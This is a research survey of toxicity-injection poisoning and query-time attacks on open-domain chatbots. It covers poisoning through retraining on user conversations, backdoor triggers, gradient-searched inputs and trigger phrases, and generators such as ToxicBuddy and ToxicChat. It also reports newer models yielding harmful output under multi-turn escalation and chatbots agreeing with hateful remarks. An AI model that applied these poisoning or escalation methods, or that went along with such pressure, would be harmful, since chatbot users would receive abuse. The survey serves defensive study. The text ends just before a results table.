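# Toxicity injection attacks on dialogue systems and the choice of victim models

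## What is a toxicity injection attack, and what kind of chatbot does it target?

In a toxicity injection attack, someone plants toxic conversations in a chatbot's training data so that the chatbot learns to give toxic replies. The chatbot may then give such replies to any user, including people who wrote nothing offensive. Security researchers distinguish this attack from a query-time attack, in which someone draws toxic replies from a chatbot through what they say to it, without changing the model.

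The two attacks differ in whom they can reach. Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues studied the query-time attack in *Why So Toxic?* (2022). Their attacker can only send messages to the chatbot and read its replies. This leaves the model's parameters, the numbers that are set in training and determine its output, unchanged, so the attacker can't affect what the chatbot later tells other people. An injection attack alters those parameters, and every later user talks to the altered model. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, who named the injection attack in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (2023), thought it unclear how hostile queries could harm benign users. That objection is stronger for a private chat, where only the attacker reads the replies, than for a public forum, where bystanders see them too. Si and colleagues also found that some inoffensive queries draw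 toxic replies, so an ordinary user could send one by accident.

Weeks and colleagues carried out two kinds of injection attack. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tries to make the victim model (the chatbot under attack) toxic whatever the user writes. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tries to make it toxic only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular word, appears in the conversation. The chatbot otherwise behaves normally, which makes the tampering harder to notice.

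*Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways toxic examples can enter a chatbot's training data. An attacker may publish a poisoned dataset in an online repository, post toxic exchanges on a forum that developers later scrape, or supply bad data as an outside contractor. If the chatbot retrains on its own conversations, the attacker can pose as a user. Even without an attacker, developers can poison a chatbot by collecting data from forums where people are already abusive.

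### How a chatbot learns to reply

The usual target is an open-domain chatbot, which converses on any subject, rather than a task-oriented system that books tables or tracks parcels. Si and colleagues say open-domain chatbots are more prone to toxicity because developers cannot easily inspect an unlimited range of topics, and because the large datasets these chatbots need usually come from social media.

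Developers build these chatbots in two stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on conversations cut into context-response pairs. The context is the last few turns of a conversation, and the response is the turn that followed. In an example from Weeks and colleagues, a user asks what the weather is like outside, the chatbot gives the temperature, the user asks about rain, and the chatbot forecasts light showers. If the forecast is the response, the three turns before it are the context.

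The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a context *c* and a response *r*, fine-tuning adjusts the parameters *θ* of the chatbot *M* so as to maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \log M_\theta(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$$

Here *r*ₜ is the token at position *t* of the response, *r*₍<ₜ₎ is the response tokens before it, and |*r*| is the length of the response. Each term is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, given the context and the response so far. Suppose a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The sum of their natural logarithms is about −2.53. Training raises this sum towards zero, which it would reach if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1.

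This formula rewards the model for reproducing whatever response the dataset holds, whether or not that response is kind, true or sensible. An injection attack relies only on this property. If an insult follows a harmless remark about the weather in the dataset, training treats the insult as the correct reply.

### Encoder-decoder and decoder-only models

The formula doesn't specify how the context reaches the part of the model that predicts the response, and this varies between chatbots. An encoder-decoder (or sequence-to-sequence) model has one network that processes the context and another that generates the reply using the first network's output. The first network can relate each word of the context to the words on both sides of it. A decoder-only model has a single network that treats context and reply as one continuous text and predicts each token from the tokens before it.

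DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft, shows the decoder-only approach plainly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, took 147 million exchanges from Reddit and joined all the turns of each into one long text. If the conversation so far occupies tokens 1 to *m* and the reply runs from *m* + 1 to *N*, the probability of the reply *T* after the history *S* is

$$p(T \mid S) = \prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

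The logarithm of this product is the same sum that Weeks and colleagues maximise, so the two designs share an objective. An attacker therefore has reason to expect either design to learn planted replies, but experiments are needed to show how readily each does so.

The distinction matters because the field has switched designs. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) described open-domain chatbots as typically encoder-decoder models, but decoder-only models now dominate. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, a comparison at Google DeepMind, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attributed the shift mostly to the success of OpenAI's GPT models rather than to any inability of encoder-decoder models. They trained both kinds at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models used computing power more efficiently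 in pretraining, but after further training on written instructions, the encoder-decoder models performed about as well or better. Cheruvu and colleagues include both designs among their victim models.

### Learning from users, and why it opens a way in

Weeks and colleagues attacked dialogue-based learning, the practice of periodically retraining a deployed chatbot on its recent conversations with users. They followed the version that Hancock, Bordes and colleagues introduced in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019) and called a self-feeding chatbot. At each turn, the chatbot estimated the user's satisfaction from their latest message. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the system stored the preceding context and the user's next message as a new context-response pair. If the estimate fell below the threshold, the chatbot apologised, asked what it should have said, and stored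 the answer for a second training task. The developers then retrained the chatbot on everything it had gathered.

The gains were largest where data was scarce. Hancock and colleagues tested how often the chatbot could pick the right reply out of 20 candidates. Trained on 20,000 examples of people talking to each other, it succeeded 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 pairs from its own deployment raised this to 35.4%, and adding 60,000 answers to its requests for feedback raised it to 39.7%. Data gathered this way can also be cheaper. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) ran the same kind of cycle inside a fantasy role-playing game with more than 13,000 players, and collected conversation for a fifth of what paid crowdworkers cost per utterance.

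In both systems, the model learns to imitate only the user's turns, though the chatbot's own turns may appear in the context. Hancock and colleagues also tried training on the chatbot's replies. When they added about 33,000 of these to the 20,000 human examples, accuracy fell from 30.3% to 19.3%. When they added only the replies that had seemed to satisfy the user, accuracy fell to 22.7%. They argue that a model trained on its own output can reinforce its existing mistakes.

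This precaution gives an attacker an opening. An attacker who poses as a user controls the side of the conversation that the chatbot will learn to copy. The chatbot says something harmless, the attacker answers with abuse, and the exchange becomes a training example in which abuse is the right response to a harmless remark. Shuster and colleagues state the assumption behind the method, which is that an engaged human gives good replies, so developers can treat those replies as "gold". Not all users are engaged in that sense. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, used conversations from the public release of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of all user messages. Most of those users were probably not trying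 to retrain the chatbot, but others have set out to teach chatbots bad behaviour, most famously with Microsoft's Tay in 2016.

The early systems had some protection that the later victim models lacked. Hancock's chatbot could not compose an insult because it chose each reply from a fixed list of 127,712 sentences. Shuster and colleagues restricted their deployed models to ready-made replies for safety, checked the whole list for offensive language, and ran a safety classifier on the players' messages. The chatbots that Weeks and colleagues attacked write their replies token by token, so they can produce sentences that nobody has vetted.

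Weeks and colleagues also left out the satisfaction filter, saying that their retrained chatbots conversed well without it. In Hancock's system, this filter discarded user replies that sounded dissatisfied, and it might also have discarded much of the crude abuse aimed at the chatbot, though the experiments don't show how much. The filter would not have kept all toxic text out of training, because Hancock's chatbot asked dissatisfied users for feedback and then trained on their answers, which nobody inspected.

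### What counts as toxic

Researchers define toxicity differently. Si and colleagues define it as offensive language that involves hate or violence. Weeks and colleagues define it as any language that is harmful to a user, such as profanity, bullying, threats, hate speech and sexual harassment. Dinan and colleagues use offensive content as an umbrella term and accept that whether a remark offends is subjective.

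In conversation, a reply that is harmless on its own can be harmful because of what it answers, a difficulty that single comments do not have. For example, "I agree with you!" is harmful when it follows a hateful statement. Dinan and colleagues therefore distinguish the instigator effect, where the chatbot produces harmful content, from the yea-sayer effect, where it goes along with harmful content from the user.

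Agreement of this kind is common in the data chatbots learn from. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers label 2,000 Reddit threads and found that 42% of human replies to offensive comments agreed with them, compared with 13% of replies to inoffensive ones. They suspect that people who disagree with an offensive comment mostly stay silent. DialoGPT and GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, were both almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Profanity was a poor guide to offensiveness, since only 3.35% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained it, compared with 66.47% of those by Reddit users. DialoGPT's developers had removed training examples whose replies contained blocklisted phrases, which reduced the profanity but did not stop the model from producing offensive replies.

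Cheruvu and colleagues apply this wider notion in their experiments by judging each reply in the context of the recent conversation. One of their two categories covers insults, threats, hate speech and other openly offensive language. The other covers agreement with a toxic remark, biased opinions about a person or group, and "risk ignorance", where the chatbot fails to recognise that a user is in distress, such as when the user hints at self-harm. They exclude bad medical advice, which Dinan and colleagues count as a chatbot safety problem.

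### Two rates with different denominators

Weeks and colleagues measure success by the response toxicity rate, the percentage of test inputs to which the chatbot gives a toxic reply. They test clean inputs, which contain neither toxic language nor a trigger, separately from inputs that contain toxic language, using 1,000 of each per trial. If 50 of the clean inputs and 400 of the toxic ones received toxic replies, the rates would be 5% and 40%. The results are best kept separate, since the pooled rate of 22.5% would describe neither kind of input. A toxicity classifier labels each reply as toxic or non-toxic, so its errors affect the rate.

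Si and colleagues use the non-toxic-to-toxic rate: the percentage of all query-reply pairs in which a non-toxic query received a toxic reply. The denominator includes pairs that began with a toxic query, although those pairs can never count towards the rate. Their own data shows what this does to the numbers. They sent posts from the politics board of the forum 4chan to the smallest version of BlenderBot, and for every 10,000 pairs the results were these:

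| | Toxic reply | Non-toxic reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic query | 317 | 2,498 | 2,815 |
| Non-toxic query | 521 | 6,664 | 7,185 |
| Total | 838 | 9,162 | 10,000 |

The non-toxic-to-toxic rate is 521 out of 10,000, or 5.21%. The response toxicity rate is 521 out of 7,185, or 7.25%, on non-toxic queries and 8.38% on all queries.

The choice of denominator can also mislead readers about which queries are more dangerous. Si and colleagues remark that in this test the non-toxic-to-toxic rate was higher than the toxic-to-toxic rate, 5.21% against 3.17%. This was because there were about two and a half times as many non-toxic posts as toxic ones. An individual toxic post was more likely than a non-toxic one to draw a toxic reply, and 317 of the 2,815 toxic posts (11.3%) did.

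The non-toxic-to-toxic rate equals the response toxicity rate on non-toxic queries multiplied by the share of queries that are non-toxic. If the same chatbot kept its 7.25% response toxicity rate on non-toxic queries, but only half the test queries were non-toxic, its non-toxic-to-toxic rate would be 3.6%. The two measures are equal when every query is non-toxic.

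## How can a user draw toxic replies from a chatbot without altering it?

A query-time attacker has to find messages that draw toxic replies from a chatbot. The first researchers to automate this picked an offensive reply in advance and searched for an input that would produce it. Later attackers gave up control over the exact wording of the reply, which let them work with less knowledge of the chatbot and use messages that looked more like ordinary conversation.

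### Searching for an input that forces a chosen reply

He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, asked whether any input could make a chatbot insult or threaten its user, even if it had learned from friendly conversations. Their victim models were recurrent encoder-decoders, an older kind of model that reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it. They trained these on three datasets: support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, telephone conversations from the Switchboard corpus, and film subtitles. They then drew up 1,000 malicious replies, nearly all of seven words or fewer, and searched for an input that would produce each one.

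The search is training in reverse. Instead of fitting the parameters *θ* to a fixed text, He and Glass held the parameters fixed and adjusted the context *c*, which in their experiments was a single sentence, to maximise

$$\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t=1}^{|r|}\log M_\theta(r_t \mid c, r_{<t}) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i=1}^{|c|}\log L(c_i \mid c_{<i})$$

The first term is the average log-probability of the malicious reply *r*. In the second term, *L* is a separate language model that rates how natural the input is. Setting *λ* to 0 allows gibberish, and setting it to 1 favours sentences that a real user might type. The algorithm improves the input one word at a time. Testing the whole vocabulary at each position would be slow, so the algorithm first computes a gradient, which estimates how much each possible replacement would help. It then tests the 100 most promising words and keeps the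 best. It goes through the sentence repeatedly until no replacement helps. Computing a gradient requires access to the model's parameters, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

The results depended on how the chatbot selected its words. When it always selected the most probable next word, the search found no inputs that produced any of the malicious replies on the Ubuntu and Switchboard chatbots. On the subtitle chatbots, whose training data contained a lot of abuse, the search found inputs for 3% to 6.6% of the malicious replies. The same algorithm found inputs for 65% to 83% of a list of ordinary replies on the Ubuntu chatbots, so a weak search algorithm doesn't explain the failures.

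Many chatbots instead pick words at random in proportion to their probability, which makes their replies more varied. For these chatbots, He and Glass counted a hit when an input made the malicious reply as probable, on average per word, as the genuine replies in their test data. Using only natural inputs, they scored hits for about 49% of the list on Ubuntu, 19% on Switchboard and 60% on subtitles. A hit means only that the reply was this probable, not that the chatbot gave it. On Ubuntu, the threshold is a probability of about 2% per word, so a four-word insult that just met it would appear about once in 380 million attempts. A typical genuine reply of that length is equally rare, because each sentence competes with a vast number of others. The results show that the models did not generally make civil sentences more probable than hostile ones. He and Glass did not measure how often a user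 would receive a hostile reply. When they required every word to reach the threshold, the hits fell to about 10% on Ubuntu and subtitles and to none on Switchboard.

He and Glass attribute the hits to the training objective, which teaches a model what to say but not what to avoid. Ubuntu users, for example, often write about "killing" frozen programs, so a model that has learned the verb can combine it with "you". More than 70% of the malicious sentences that passed the stricter test on Ubuntu did not appear in the training data. A chatbot could therefore still compose insults even if every insult were deleted from its training data.

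Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Say What I Want*, showed that an attacker could steer a chatbot without seeing its parameters. They trained a second model to write inputs that would draw out a target reply, and rewarded it according to how close the chatbot's actual reply came in meaning. The second model found working inputs for a considerable share of the target replies, but those targets were ordinary tweets and chatbot replies, not a list of abuse.

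### Trigger phrases

An input made to draw out one reply is of limited use. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short phrase that would push a model towards racist text whatever message came after it. They attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that continues a text and was not built for conversation. Like He and Glass, they used gradients to choose replacement tokens, but they scored each phrase by how probable it made a set of racist statements, and 30 statements were enough to guide the search.

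The search produced six tokens of near-gibberish. With this phrase as the prompt, 63 of 100 samples from GPT-2 contained an explicitly racist statement. Wallace and colleagues also classed 98 of the 100 as racial or offensive, but that figure is less informative because the phrase named a racial group. When the prompt was the group's name alone, only 2% of samples were explicitly racist, so most of the effect came from the rest of the phrase. The phrase was almost as effective on a version of GPT-2 that was three times as large and was not used in the search, where the rate was 58%. An attacker could therefore find a phrase using a model they control and pass it on to people with no technical skill.

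However, a defender can easily detect gibberish by measuring its perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues, 2022) reports a perplexity of about 39 for DialoGPT's normal conversation and about 10 million for phrases of the kind Wallace and colleagues had found. Adding a fluency term to the search, as He and Glass had done, lowered the phrases' perplexity only to about 10,000.

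Mehrabi and colleagues got it down to about 160 by having a chatbot write the attack. They searched for single trigger words and gave each one, along with the conversation so far, to DialoGPT, which wrote a full message. Toxicity classifiers scored these candidates, and the attacker sent the most toxic one. Another copy of DialoGPT was the victim in 100 conversations, and the attack came at the third turn. Human raters judged about 20% of the victim's next replies to be toxic, roughly the same as for the gibberish phrases. The attack also worked when the attacker used one classifier to choose the message and the researchers used two others to judge the replies, which suggests that the replies were really toxic and had not just fooled a classifier.

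These messages were fluent but offensive. When Mehrabi and colleagues sent the least toxic candidate instead of the most toxic, the attack was less effective than any other version they tried. A chatbot that screened incoming messages for abuse could have blocked many of the effective ones.

### Messages that look harmless

Si and colleagues tried to get toxic replies with messages that a toxicity filter would let through. To measure how often this happens by chance, they first sampled a million posts from 4chan's politics board and a million from Reddit, and sent them one at a time to two chatbots: the smallest BlenderBot, and TwitterBot, a larger model fine-tuned on Twitter conversations. Perspective API, a Google classifier, scored every post and reply from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.5 or higher as toxic.

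The non-toxic-to-toxic rate for the 4chan posts was 5.21% on BlenderBot and 2.68% on TwitterBot. Posts from Reddit forums about films, humour, politics and world news had rates between 0.45% and 1.46%, and the politics posts had the highest of these on both chatbots.

A post counts as "non-toxic" here if it scored below 0.5. Some of the successful posts are still plainly prejudiced, such as a question about whether a man was "really" Jewish, which scored 0.491. Others are innocuous, such as a question about what a television cartoon had meant by something, which scored 0.058 and received an antisemitic reply.

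Si and colleagues looked for common features in the non-toxic posts that had drawn toxic replies from BlenderBot. Many mentioned race, gender or politics, and many were questions. Some were generic questions containing an unusual name, and the researchers suspect that a rare word leads the model to produce nearly random text. These patterns are suggestive, but the counts leave out posts that failed, so it is unclear whether questions work better than statements or are simply common on 4chan.

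They also sorted the successful posts into 100 clusters by meaning and found that the clusters with the mildest posts tended to have the most toxic replies. Toxic posts were still more likely to succeed on both BlenderBot and TwitterBot; on TwitterBot, 15.3% of them drew a toxic reply, against 3.7% of non-toxic ones.

The successful posts then became training data for an attack. Si and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on them so that it would write new messages of the same sort, and called the system ToxicBuddy. They built one version from the posts that had worked on BlenderBot and another from those that had worked on TwitterBot, generated 3,000 messages with each, and sent them to the same chatbot. The last column below, calculated from their results, leaves out the toxic messages:

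| Victim model | Source of messages | Non-toxic-to-toxic rate | Response toxicity rate on non-toxic messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot (small) | 4chan posts | 5.21% | 7.3% |
| BlenderBot (small) | ToxicBuddy | 2.70% | 2.8% |
| TwitterBot | 4chan posts | 2.68% | 3.7% |
| TwitterBot | ToxicBuddy | 23.47% | 25.4% |

ToxicBuddy worked very well on TwitterBot but failed on BlenderBot, where copying posts straight from 4chan would have worked better. Si and colleagues think BlenderBot may be so sensitive to exact wording that small changes to a successful post stop it from drawing a toxic reply. If so, imitating successful posts is a poor strategy against BlenderBot.

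Two changes improved the TwitterBot version. Making each message begin with one of 30 three-word openings that were common among the successful posts raised the non-toxic-to-toxic rate to 32.60%. Many of the successful openings were the start of a "why" question, so this is better evidence than the word counts that the form of a message matters. The highest rate, 37.67%, came from fine-tuning GPT-2 on only the 25 message clusters whose replies had been most toxic. Both changes made the messages more repetitive, which might help a defender spot them. Neither was tested on the small BlenderBot.

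All of these figures share a weakness because Perspective API both selected the posts that ToxicBuddy learned from and classified the results. If the API tends to mislabel a certain kind of harmless reply as toxic, ToxicBuddy will learn to draw that kind of reply, and those replies will be counted as successes.

Preparing the attack requires many replies from a chatbot, but none have to come from the victim. Si and colleagues also used ToxicBuddy on three chatbots that had not been used to train it, with lower but still appreciable success.

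### Attacking over several turns

Si and colleagues started a new conversation for every message. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied longer conversations in *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots*. They took ToxicBuddy messages that had failed to draw toxic replies on their own and sent them in sequences of five.

In Chen and colleagues' main example, the victim is DialoGPT. The first message asks whether anyone else hates a certain man, and DialoGPT answers as if he were a sports coach. It keeps talking about sports when the next two messages ask about Donald Trump and Americans. When asked why it still supports "these guys", it compares a team to a "dumpster fire". The fifth message asks about Jewish people, and DialoGPT replies with an insult that reuses the word "dump". Perspective API scored the five replies at 0.16, 0.18, 0.27, 0.30 and 0.67, so only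 the last counted as toxic. When the researchers sent each of the five messages in a separate conversation, every reply scored 0.45 or less.

The mechanism is plausible because DialoGPT's earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so an insult aimed at a sports team can reappear in an answer about something else. But the example is weaker than it looks. All five messages also appear among the sample queries that Si and colleagues published, and three of them had drawn hostile replies from DialoGPT when sent alone. Si and colleagues had the chatbot search for its most probable reply, whereas Chen and colleagues let it choose words partly at random. Whether a message draws a hostile reply on its own can therefore depend on chance or on how the chatbot is set to choose its replies.

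To automate the attack, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of DialoGPT to lead conversations towards toxicity. They called it ToxicChat, which is also the name of an unrelated dataset of user messages for testing toxicity classifiers. They trained the model on 1,000 artificial conversations, each made of ten unrelated online comments. In the most effective version, the comments ran from least to most toxic so that the model would learn to escalate.

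The opening message mattered too. Chen and colleagues used sentences from Reddit to start 500 conversations between ToxicChat and DialoGPT, and 205 different openings led to a toxic reply. Only 37 of these drew a toxic reply when sent to DialoGPT as single messages. The other 168, or 82%, would have passed a safety check that tests one message at a time.

This result doesn't show that those 168 sentences caused the toxic replies, because a five-turn conversation gives the chatbot five chances to produce one, and ToxicChat wrote every message after the first. Even if each reply had a constant 10% chance of being toxic, 41% of conversations would contain at least one toxic reply. Comparing different openings gives better evidence. When Chen and colleagues switched from openings in a public dataset to their own collection, the share of conversations with a toxic reply rose from 41% to 65% on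 the large DialoGPT, from 60% to 67% on the small BlenderBot, and only from 33% to 34% on the large BlenderBot. They had collected the openings in conversations with a smaller DialoGPT, which may explain why the increase was largest on another DialoGPT model.

Chen and colleagues report two success rates for each attack, and the difference between them is large. Their toxic sentence generation rate is the share of conversations in which the victim gave any toxic reply. Their non-toxic-to-toxic rate is the share in which it gave a toxic reply to a non-toxic message. These were the results over 100 conversations per row:

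| Victim model | Source of messages | Any toxic reply | Toxic reply to a non-toxic message |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot (small) | ToxicChat | 67% | 11% |
| | Offensive messages from crowdworkers | 76% | 10% |
| | Messages written to bait a chatbot | 15% | 4% |
| BlenderBot (large) | ToxicChat | 34% | 10% |
| | Offensive messages from crowdworkers | 24% | 4% |
| | Messages written to bait a chatbot | 10% | 7% |
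| DialoGPT (large) | ToxicChat | 65% | 12% |
| | Offensive messages from crowdworkers | 3% | 6% |
| | Messages written to bait a chatbot | 17% | 12% |

In 56 of the 67 conversations where the small BlenderBot gave a toxic reply, it did so only after ToxicChat had written something toxic. ToxicChat's messages in these tests had an average toxicity between 0.46 and 0.49, just under the threshold, so many must have been over it. The 67% rate mostly measures how the chatbot responds to abuse, and crowdworkers' plain insults had a higher rate, 76%. Chen and colleagues set out to show that a conversation can turn toxic without an openly toxic prompt, and the rates of 10% to 12% come closer to showing that.

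On that measure, ToxicChat's advantage is small. It tied with the human-written bait on the large DialoGPT and was within a percentage point of the plain insults on the small BlenderBot. With 100 conversations, a result of 12% is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 20%, so most of these differences could be chance. One row must also contain an error, because it lists offensive messages as drawing toxic replies to non-toxic messages in 6% of conversations with the large DialoGPT, but toxic replies of any kind in only 3%. The smaller DialoGPT, from which Chen and colleagues had built ToxicChat, gave similar figures, with 42% and 13% in the best version.

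Chen and colleagues borrowed the term "non-toxic-to-toxic rate" from Si and colleagues, but they calculate it over whole conversations rather than single query-reply pairs. If the five turns were independent, a rate of 11% per conversation would correspond to about 2.3% per message. ToxicChat's results therefore don't show that several turns work better than one well-chosen message.

### Gradual escalation in newer models

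Unlike DialoGPT and the early BlenderBots, current language models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but single messages can still get past this training. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) describes EvoTox, a system that repeatedly rephrases a message and keeps the versions that draw more toxic replies. It raised toxicity in five models with 7 to 671 billion parameters, and human raters found its messages natural. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) used a similar evolutionary search to draw toxic text from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model.

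Spreading a harmful request over several turns often works where a single message fails. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) gave models 132 harmful goals, first as one request and then as a conversation in which a simulated user asked for one step at a time. The share of goals with a harmful outcome rose from 0% to 14% on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, from 1% to 42% on Qwen3-4B, and from 10% to 86% on Llama 3.1 8B. As with ToxicChat, part of such an increase may come from having more attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) raises the same problem for comparisons between multi-turn attacks, since one method may beat another simply because it searches for longer.

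Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, avoided this problem by measuring the share of safe replies at each point in a conversation. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for the same harmful thing. In three models with downloadable weights, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies. The number of attempts cannot explain this fall, because the rate is measured per reply. The user did not simply become more aggressive either, since a safety classifier rated the user's messages as safer over time while the model's replies got worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further ones more likely, though they warn that a mild-looking follow-up can still serve a harmful aim.

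Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, examined the internal activity of three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to find out why such attacks succeed. As an attack went on, harmful conversations became easier to distinguish from harmless ones in this activity. But the pattern that marked harmfulness was only weakly related to the pattern that separated failed attacks from successful ones. A model's internal activity may therefore reflect that a conversation has become harmful without causing the model to refuse. Husieva and Alvarez observed these patterns without altering them, so they cannot say whether the weak relationship causes the models' failures to refuse.

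Most work on escalation concerns dangerous assistance, such as advice on weapons or help with fraud, and abusive language may escalate differently. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) covers 3,110 arguments in Bangla between pairs of language models. Each argument was 16 turns long and based on derogatory language. The average escalation score was 1.04 out of 5, and the models introduced new slurs in only 0.68% of the arguments (about 21). The model cast as the aggressor was usually the one to calm things down. A human attacker, or a model trained to provoke as ToxicChat was, would have no reason to do that.

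## How can someone who only talks to a chatbot train it to be toxic?

When a chatbot uses dialogue-based learning, an attacker's messages can become training data. Weeks and colleagues used their indiscriminate attack to test how toxic a chatbot becomes when some of its users try to teach it to be abusive.

### What the attacker controls

The attacker has one or more ordinary user accounts. Software writes all the messages, so the attack needs no human effort once it is running. Weeks and colleagues suspect that people carried out the attack on Tay by hand. The attacker writes only one side of some of the conversations and has no control over the training process, other users' messages or the chatbot's replies. In traditional poisoning attacks, the attacker has full control over the training data.

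Someone who only talks to a chatbot can train it to be toxic because the chatbot learns to copy the user's side of the conversation. When the attacker answers a harmless remark with an insult, the model learns to insult polite users. If the chatbot then apologises and the attacker insults it again, the context of the second insult includes the first, so the model also learns to answer abuse with more abuse. Weeks and colleagues want the model to learn both habits so that the attack affects both polite and rude users.

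The attacker gets more chances to teach the chatbot to be toxic after a toxic context than after a clean one. In these experiments, a context is three turns long, and the user and the chatbot alternate. If the attacker fills all five user turns of a ten-turn conversation with insults, only the first insult follows a clean context. Each later one has the attacker's previous insult two turns before it. In a public forum, if a polite user spoke between two insults, the earlier insult would be four turns back and outside the context.

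### One retraining cycle

The victim model described here is DD-BART. Weeks and colleagues made it by fine-tuning BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder model with 140 million parameters, on DailyDialog, a set of 13,118 conversations from websites for learners of English. They also attacked a version of BlenderBot, which was harder to make toxic towards polite users.

The retraining step required conversations with the victim model itself, so existing datasets could not be used. Recruiting thousands of people to talk to it would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, since some would have been exposed to abuse. The researchers instead used a larger BlenderBot model, with about a billion parameters, to simulate the benign users, although real people might talk differently.

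The researchers generated 24,000 ten-turn conversations, each starting with a line from PersonaChat, a dataset of chats between pairs of crowdworkers playing assigned characters. Two chatbots talking to each other tend to repeat themselves, so the researchers discarded replies that copied a long stretch of the context and made the models less likely to reuse words. In a chosen share of the conversations, the attacker's software took over the user's turns.

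The researchers then cut the conversations into context-response pairs, using only the user's turns as responses, as in Hancock and colleagues' system. Five user turns in each of 24,000 conversations gave 120,000 pairs. For each of five trials, they picked 60,000 pairs at random and trained a fresh copy of DD-BART on them, going through the data six times. They then gave each copy 1,000 clean inputs from PersonaChat and 1,000 toxic inputs from Reddit.

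Retraining without an attacker did no visible harm. An automatic score for how well replies fit their context rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and one for linguistic quality from 0.81 to 0.83. The retrained chatbot gave toxic replies to none of the clean inputs and 0.64% of the toxic ones, so the much higher rates under attack come from the poisoned conversations.

The injection rate in these experiments is the share of conversations that contain at least one toxic message from the attacker. At a rate of 1%, the attacker takes part in 240 of the 24,000 conversations and writes at most 1,200 toxic turns. A trial uses half of all the pairs, so about 600 of its 60,000 pairs are poisoned. At 40%, about 24,000 are poisoned. Because the attacker fills every available user turn, poisoning 1% of conversations also poisons about 1% of pairs, the unit Cheruvu and colleagues use. If the attacker sent only one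 insult per conversation, a 1% injection rate would poison 0.2% of the pairs.

### Three ways to write the insults

If an attacker sent the same insult every time, a developer could easily find it by searching the data for duplicates. Weeks and colleagues compared three sources of more varied abuse.

The simplest source of toxic messages was an existing dataset of tweets. The researchers took tweets that human annotators had labelled as explicitly abusive, shortened them to the usual length of a chat message, and were left with 1,351. The software chose tweets at random and ignored what the chatbot had just said. At an injection rate of 40%, it had to fill 48,000 user turns, so each tweet appeared about 36 times in the full set of conversations.

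The most laborious source was a toxic chatbot that the researchers trained themselves. They fine-tuned BART on 249,000 Reddit exchanges that their toxicity classifier had scored above 99%. Even then, the chatbot gave toxic replies to only 40% of clean inputs, which the researchers attribute to BART's mostly clean pretraining. To compensate, they had it write several candidate replies for each turn and used the classifier to pick the most toxic.

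The third source needed no training. The researchers gave GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, an instruction to be rude, one example of a rude exchange, and the victim's latest message to answer. They rotated eight such prompts and again used a classifier to select toxic output. GPT-J produced abuse reliably only when the example in the prompt was explicitly abusive.

Weeks and colleagues expected a chatbot's replies to be easier to learn than random tweets, because the replies can relate to the conversation, while the tweets do so only by accident. If someone mentions an umbrella and the reply mocks the umbrella, the context helps to predict the reply. Thousands of such pairs also share a pattern of insulting something from the context, which the model can apply to conversations it has never seen. To reproduce a tweet that attacks a politician after a remark about the weather,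 the model must memorise the tweet or learn that abuse is sometimes unrelated to the context.

Research on ordinary dialogue data gives this idea some support. *Filtering Noisy Dialogue Corpora by Connectivity and Content Relatedness* (Akama, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) examined film subtitles. Developers often train chatbots on subtitles by treating each line as a reply to the one before, but human raters found only about half of these pairs acceptable as dialogue. Chatbots gave better replies when they were trained without the pairs that had unrelated topics or lacked a typical link between phrases, such as a "why" and a "because". Mismatched pairs are therefore poor training data for conversation, though a model might still pick up their tone.

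*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) offers a closer comparison. It trained language models to mention a fast-food brand, using either existing answers with the brand inserted at a random point or new answers that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote to include it. The GPT-3.5 answers had more effect on the victim models. Another language model also found them more predictable, with a perplexity of 4.86 compared with 7.38 for the edited answers, so training had to change the victim models less.

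However, the answers with the inserted phrase were slightly closer in topic to the questions. GPT-3.5's answers therefore seem to have had an advantage in that experiment because they were predictable, not because they matched the topic well. Either property could make a toxic chatbot's output easier to learn than random tweets, but Weeks and colleagues did not measure the two separately.

### How toxic DD-BART became

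The table gives the response toxicity rates, averaged over the five trials:

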